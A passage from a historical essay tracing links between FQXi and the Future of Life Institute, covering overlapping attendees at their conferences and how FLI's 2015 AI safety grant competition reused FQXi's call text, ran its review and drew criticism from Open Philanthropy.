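One subject, existential risk, did carry over from the Vieques conference. FQXi's *Talks & Extras* page lists a panel there titled "How Can We Manage Existential Risk?", although it is not on the schedule. The panel appears under "Science and Society", next to the one Tallinn sat on. The page does not name the speakers, but people at the FQXi conference were evidently discussing existential risk before FLI existed.

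None of the organisers appears to have named FQXi's meetings as the model for San Juan, so the link is an inference. Aguirre did not mention them on AXRP, even when the interviewer brought up FLI's conferences on "nice tropical islands", and a UC Santa Cruz Magazine profile described FQXi's biennial conferences and the San Juan meeting without connecting them. The format alone is weak evidence, because panels, breakout groups and pleasant surroundings are common at academic retreats. But Tegmark and Aguirre had organised a conference with nearly the same timetable in the same part of the world a year before, and it would be surprising if they had not drawn on it.

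### Who was at both conferences

The attendee list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* has 77 names, and the Vieques programme has 53. Only four people appear in both: Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. But the caption of FLI's group photograph does not name Koch. If he did not attend the San Juan conference, the only people known to have been at both are three of FLI's founders.

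Neither list is complete. FQXi names five people who gave short talks at Vieques but are not in the programme, and the San Juan photograph shows seven people, including the writer Sam Harris, who are not on the attendee list. None of these twelve is known to have attended both conferences.

At least eleven of the guests in San Juan worked for Google, including its subsidiary DeepMind. Another seven were from FHI, five from MIRI and three from CSER, counting Tallinn. Most of the others were entrepreneurs, investors, or academics in AI, economics, law or philosophy. The only physics professor besides Tegmark and Aguirre was Marin Soljačić, Tegmark's colleague at MIT.

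CSER had closer ties to the guests than FQXi did. The guest list included its founders Tallinn and Huw Price, its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and at least five of its advisers: Margaret Boden, Musk, Russell, Murray Shanahan and Tegmark. These eight people are twice the overlap with Vieques. The AI researchers on the organising committee probably attracted many of the rest, since an invitation from Russell or Hassabis would have meant more to a computer scientist than one from two cosmologists.

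A comparison with a single conference understates FQXi's connections. Bostrom attended the San Juan conference but was not in the Vieques programme, although he was apparently an FQXi adviser. A full list of FQXi's members might reveal a few more connected guests. Even so, FQXi's network can account for only a small part of the guest list, though that part included Tallinn, who paid for the conference.

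## The 2015 AI safety grants and the people who worked for both institutes

In January 2015, shortly after speaking at the San Juan conference, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI opened a grant competition the same month and named 37 winners on 1 July. Parts of its call for applications came almost word for word from an FQXi call, so FQXi's influence is easier to document in the grant competition than at the conference, but it is much harder to show that FQXi, as an organisation, did any of the work.

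### From Musk's gift to the awards

Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, written for FLI, that Musk made the gift after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter. FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first competition and keep the other $4 million for the areas that proved most promising.

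The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set out the rules. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support small teams for up to three years. Centre grants of up to $1.5 million would pay for a research centre on AI policy. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and a fifth to policy, with the rest split evenly between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

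Applications had to be "topical" and "impactful". A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable, including work on near-term problems that could be a first step toward solving longer-term ones. Reviewers judged impact by the expected benefit per dollar, much as FQXi's reviewers did.

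FLI also capped overheads, the amount a university adds to a grant to cover buildings and administration, at 15 percent. American universities usually charge federal agencies much more. Applicants whose institutions objected could ask FLI about other organisations that would administer the grant.

Tegmark (2015) announced in *AI grant results* on 30 March that FLI had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter, about 75 teams, to submit full proposals by 17 May. A review panel met in late June and chose about half of these teams to receive grants.

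By then the competition had a second funder. Open Philanthropy had followed it since the call came out, in case good proposals went unfunded. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it settled on $1,186,000 after attending the panel meeting. The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's contribution, which he had capped at $6 million for this round and required FLI to spend evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would draw only on the first year's money, so funding short projects would have left some of the later money unspent.

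About eighteen months into the research, Open Philanthropy wrote in a follow-up that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. It thought FLI might have paid for some of them anyway by trimming other grants.

The winners received 32 project grants, one centre grant and four grants for conferences and education. Nick Bostrom received by far the largest, $1.5 million for an Oxford-Cambridge policy centre. Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how to align machines' values with people's. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 for AI systems that detect situations their designers did not anticipate. Paul Christiano of Berkeley received $50,000 to study systems that act as a human overseer would want, without the overseer having to step in each time.

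The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to $6.7 million, and FLI did not explain the difference. Education and conferences got about 7 percent of the listed money, less than half the share FLI had expected for education alone.

Some of the winners already had ties to FLI. Bostrom and Russell were on its advisory board, and Bart Selman, who won $24,950, had helped organise the San Juan conference. FQXi also awarded grants to one of its own advisers, John Barrow, in 2013 and 2015. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and both institutes used outside reviewers.

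### A call based on FQXi's

FLI's call closely follows the one for FQXi's 2013 "Physics of Information" round, which Mladiinfo reposted. Both institutes used two stages, with the same length limits for project grants. The wording is often the same too:

| Subject | FQXi, 2013 | FLI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of review | "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies" | The same words |
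| Work nobody else would fund | "would otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available monies" | "would otherwise go unperformed due to lack of available resources" |
| Measure of impact | "expected scientific impact per dollar" | "expected positive impact per dollar" |
| Warning to applicants | "however positive FQXi may be about a proposal at any stage" | "however positive FLI may be about a proposal at any stage" |

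FQXi had been using some of this language for years. Aguirre (2006), in *The Foundational Questions Institute*, described research that would "otherwise go unperformed due to lack of funding". FQXi's Brendan Foster (2010), in *(Guest Post) FQXi*, called it "an independent, philanthropically funded non-profit organization", and FLI used the same words about itself five years later. FLI's mission "to catalyze and support research and initiatives" also resembles FQXi's, which was to "catalyze, support, and disseminate research".

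Mladiinfo's repost is second-hand, but there is good reason to trust it. The Technion's *Physics of Information*, a notice for the Israeli university's own researchers, gives the same deadline, budget and requirements for the first stage. The Fetzer Franklin Fund's *Consciousness in the Physical World* shows that FQXi also used several of the same sentences in its 2020 call on consciousness.

FLI even seems to have edited FQXi's text and missed an outdated cross-reference. FQXi's calls put the evaluation criteria in Section III. FLI put its criteria in Section II and cited that section correctly for initial proposals, but it told applicants that reviewers would judge full proposals by the criteria in "Section III", which was about how to apply. The same wrong number appears in the Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers for applicants.

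FLI did adapt the call to its new subject. It dropped FQXi's requirement that research be "foundational" and added the centre grants. In its list of funding sources it did not want to duplicate, it replaced the Department of Energy with DARPA (the US military's research agency) and companies' own research budgets. It also preferred teams that would make their papers and software freely available.

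FLI also made it easier for newcomers to apply. When FQXi launched its first round, a reader of Aguirre's post complained that applicants seemed to need five publications on their proposed topic. Aguirre replied that FQXi would not automatically reject people without them, but that the team's qualifications in the subject would count. FLI told applicants they didn't need relevant publications and that it wanted to attract people from other areas. This was sensible, since few academics had published on AI safety.

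Like FQXi, FLI paid its grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The fund dealt with the universities' grants offices, while FLI kept in touch with the researchers and monitored their progress. FQXi's account was called the Foundational Questions Institute Fund, and there is no sign that FLI used it.

Some of the two institutes' grantees had another intermediary in common, Theiss Research, a nonprofit that administers research grants. Two of FLI's winners, Long Ouyang and Kaj Sotala, held their grants there. According to FQXi, two of its 2013 grantees, Iosif Bena and Olimpia Lombardi, had done the same. Tegmark and Aguirre may have suggested Theiss to FLI's applicants, or the applicants may have found it themselves.

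The resemblance between the calls is strong evidence that FLI started from FQXi's procedures. Reusing them saved FLI from designing a grant competition from scratch in the few weeks after Musk's gift. But FQXi's calls were public, and FQXi's founders were now running FLI, so FLI could have reused the text without help from FQXi's staff.

### Who ran the review

No known primary source supports the idea that FQXi helped run the review. FLI stated in its call that it would manage "the peer review and administration" itself. FQXi doesn't appear in Tegmark's update on the applications, FLI's press release, or either of Open Philanthropy's accounts of the competition.

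Of these documents, FLI's 2015 annual report is the most likely to acknowledge such help. In it, FLI counted sixteen grant reviewers and thanked its donors, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and fourteen core team members and volunteers. It did not thank FQXi, and Foster, who had publicised FQXi's 2010 round, is not among the fourteen. FLI spent at most 2 percent of its $2.9 million budget, or about $58,000, on "Grant Peer Review". It did not identify the people or organisations it paid, so the report does not quite rule out a payment to FQXi.

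Daniel Dewey is the person most clearly connected with administering the grants. He came from the Future of Humanity Institute and had co-written the research priorities document. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, called him an FLI programme officer who oversaw the grants. Open Philanthropy described him as "highly involved in helping FLI administer" the competition, and later hired him to run its own work on AI risk. Dewey had the knowledge of AI safety that FQXi's staff presumably lacked.

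Open Philanthropy contributed people as well as money. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for advancing eleven proposals to the second stage, and ten advanced. Four of those ten won grants, and Open Philanthropy believed they would probably have been rejected early without him. Howie Lempel, the staff member who had attended the San Juan conference, helped with logistics and reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit Musk's three-year rule.

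FQXi also ran its own grant round in 2015, on the physics of "events". Initial proposals were due on 15 February, two weeks before FLI's deadline (FQXi, 2015). FQXi announced the winners on 21 July, three weeks after FLI announced its own, according to the Institute for Quantum Computing's *Two IQC members approved for funding through the Physics of What Happens* (2015). It made 22 awards worth $2.0 million. None of the lead researchers also won an FLI grant that year.

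Tegmark was involved in both competitions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Physics of What Happens* names him as director of the FQXi programme from April 2015, when he was also FLI's president. He could have applied what he learned in one competition to the other almost immediately, and FQXi is more likely to have influenced FLI this way than through any formal arrangement.

### Praise and criticism

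Open Philanthropy was very happy with the outcome. It thought the review panel was strong and had chosen proposals for their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers. It was particularly impressed that so many good researchers had applied at short notice on such an unusual topic. It also described FLI's mistakes in some detail.

Many of its complaints were about the rushed schedule. FLI worked faster than FQXi had in 2013, although it had more applications and more money to distribute:

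| | FQXi, 2013 | FLI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial applications | 211 | About 300 |
| Initial deadline | 16 January | 1 March |
| Invitations to the second stage | About 1 March | About 21 March |
| Full proposals due | 30 April | 17 May |
| Earliest start for grants | 1 September | 1 September |
| Total awarded | $3.0 million | About $7 million |

FLI gave its reviewers about three weeks to screen the initial applications, half as long as FQXi had allowed. It then had only six weeks between receiving the full proposals and announcing the winners.

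Some applicants didn't know what research was eligible, which Open Philanthropy thought was partly unavoidable in a new field. Others were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate the 15 percent limit on overheads with their universities. Applicants also worried about who was on the review panel.

The most serious complaint concerned the size of the grants. Although FLI had advertised project grants of about $100,000 or more, it told finalists that they would have a better chance if they asked for less. Ten of the 32 project grants ended up below $100,000. Some applicants considered withdrawing because a long proposal no longer seemed worth the effort. Open Philanthropy suspected that this had driven away some strong teams from leading institutions, though it had not been able to ask the teams that withdrew. It also suspected that this might help explain why deep learning, the method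 behind most of the recent progress in AI, was underrepresented among the winners.

FQXi's model may be partly to blame for this. Its grants averaged about $80,000. A theoretical physicist can do a lot with a modest sum that pays for time to think, but AI researchers often need to employ students and engineers. Open Philanthropy later noticed that many of FLI's three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI had also kept FQXi's fifteen-page limit for full proposals, and the length of the proposals was part of the problem.

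But FLI's advice to ask for less came from its first-round reviewers, who were AI experts, not physicists. Neither the rushed schedule nor the confusing messages came from FQXi's rules. Tegmark and Aguirre knew how physicists apply for money, but that knowledge did not transfer to FLI's AI grants as easily as FQXi's forms did. Open Philanthropy concluded that FLI should have taken more advice from people who had run grant competitions in AI, and resolved to have researchers in the relevant field check its own application materials in future.

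Open Philanthropy also had trouble getting frank information from FLI. After the first stage, FLI gave it an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led it to expect. It attributed this to FLI's awkward position as both a partner and an organisation asking it for money. It also took the blame for a misunderstanding over the announcement of its own grant.

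Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat risky for FLI to rely entirely on volunteers, even though this kept costs down. It mentioned that FLI had no public relations professional despite the press attention. In March 2016 Open Philanthropy gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to organise and administer a second call for proposals on AI risk.

The research produced mixed results. By the time Open Philanthropy followed up, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and Open Philanthropy said it might have funded nine others itself. These judgements were tentative, and Dewey had helped to run the programme he was assessing.

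Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. Carroll had raised a similar doubt about FQXi's first projects. Reviewers cannot easily tell what an applicant would have done without the grant.

### The people and money they shared

Only Tegmark and Aguirre are documented as having held leading posts at both institutes:

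| | Posts at FQXi | Posts at FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | Co-founder; joint scientific director in 2006; president of the board and co-chair of the scientific council in 2026 | Co-founder; president and chief executive in 2026 |
| Max Tegmark | Co-founder; joint scientific director in 2006; director of the "Physics of What Happens" programme, 2015–18 | Co-founder; president in 2015; chair in 2026 |

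Tegmark's work for FQXi continued after 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Information as Fuel Grant Program* names him in connection with an FQXi programme that ran from December 2018 to December 2022. In 2026, FQXi lists him only as a founder. Chief scientific officer David Sloan and chief operating officer Kavita Rajanna now direct the institute's leadership team, which also includes Aguirre.

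Aguirre, who leads FLI and chairs FQxI's board, is the main link between the institutes today. Nobody else on FQxI's current staff or board is listed among FLI's staff and directors. These current lists don't show who worked for both in 2015, because people may have left since. Advisers such as Martin Rees had ties to both institutes, but advising is different from working for them.

There is no documented payment between the two institutes either. FQXi credited FLI as a sponsor of the 2014 essay contest, but that does not show that FLI itself paid anything. FLI's 2015 annual report names Musk, Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and four smaller donors, and neither FQXi nor a Templeton charity is among them. The institutes' tax returns would be better evidence, since American nonprofits have to report their larger grants to other organisations.
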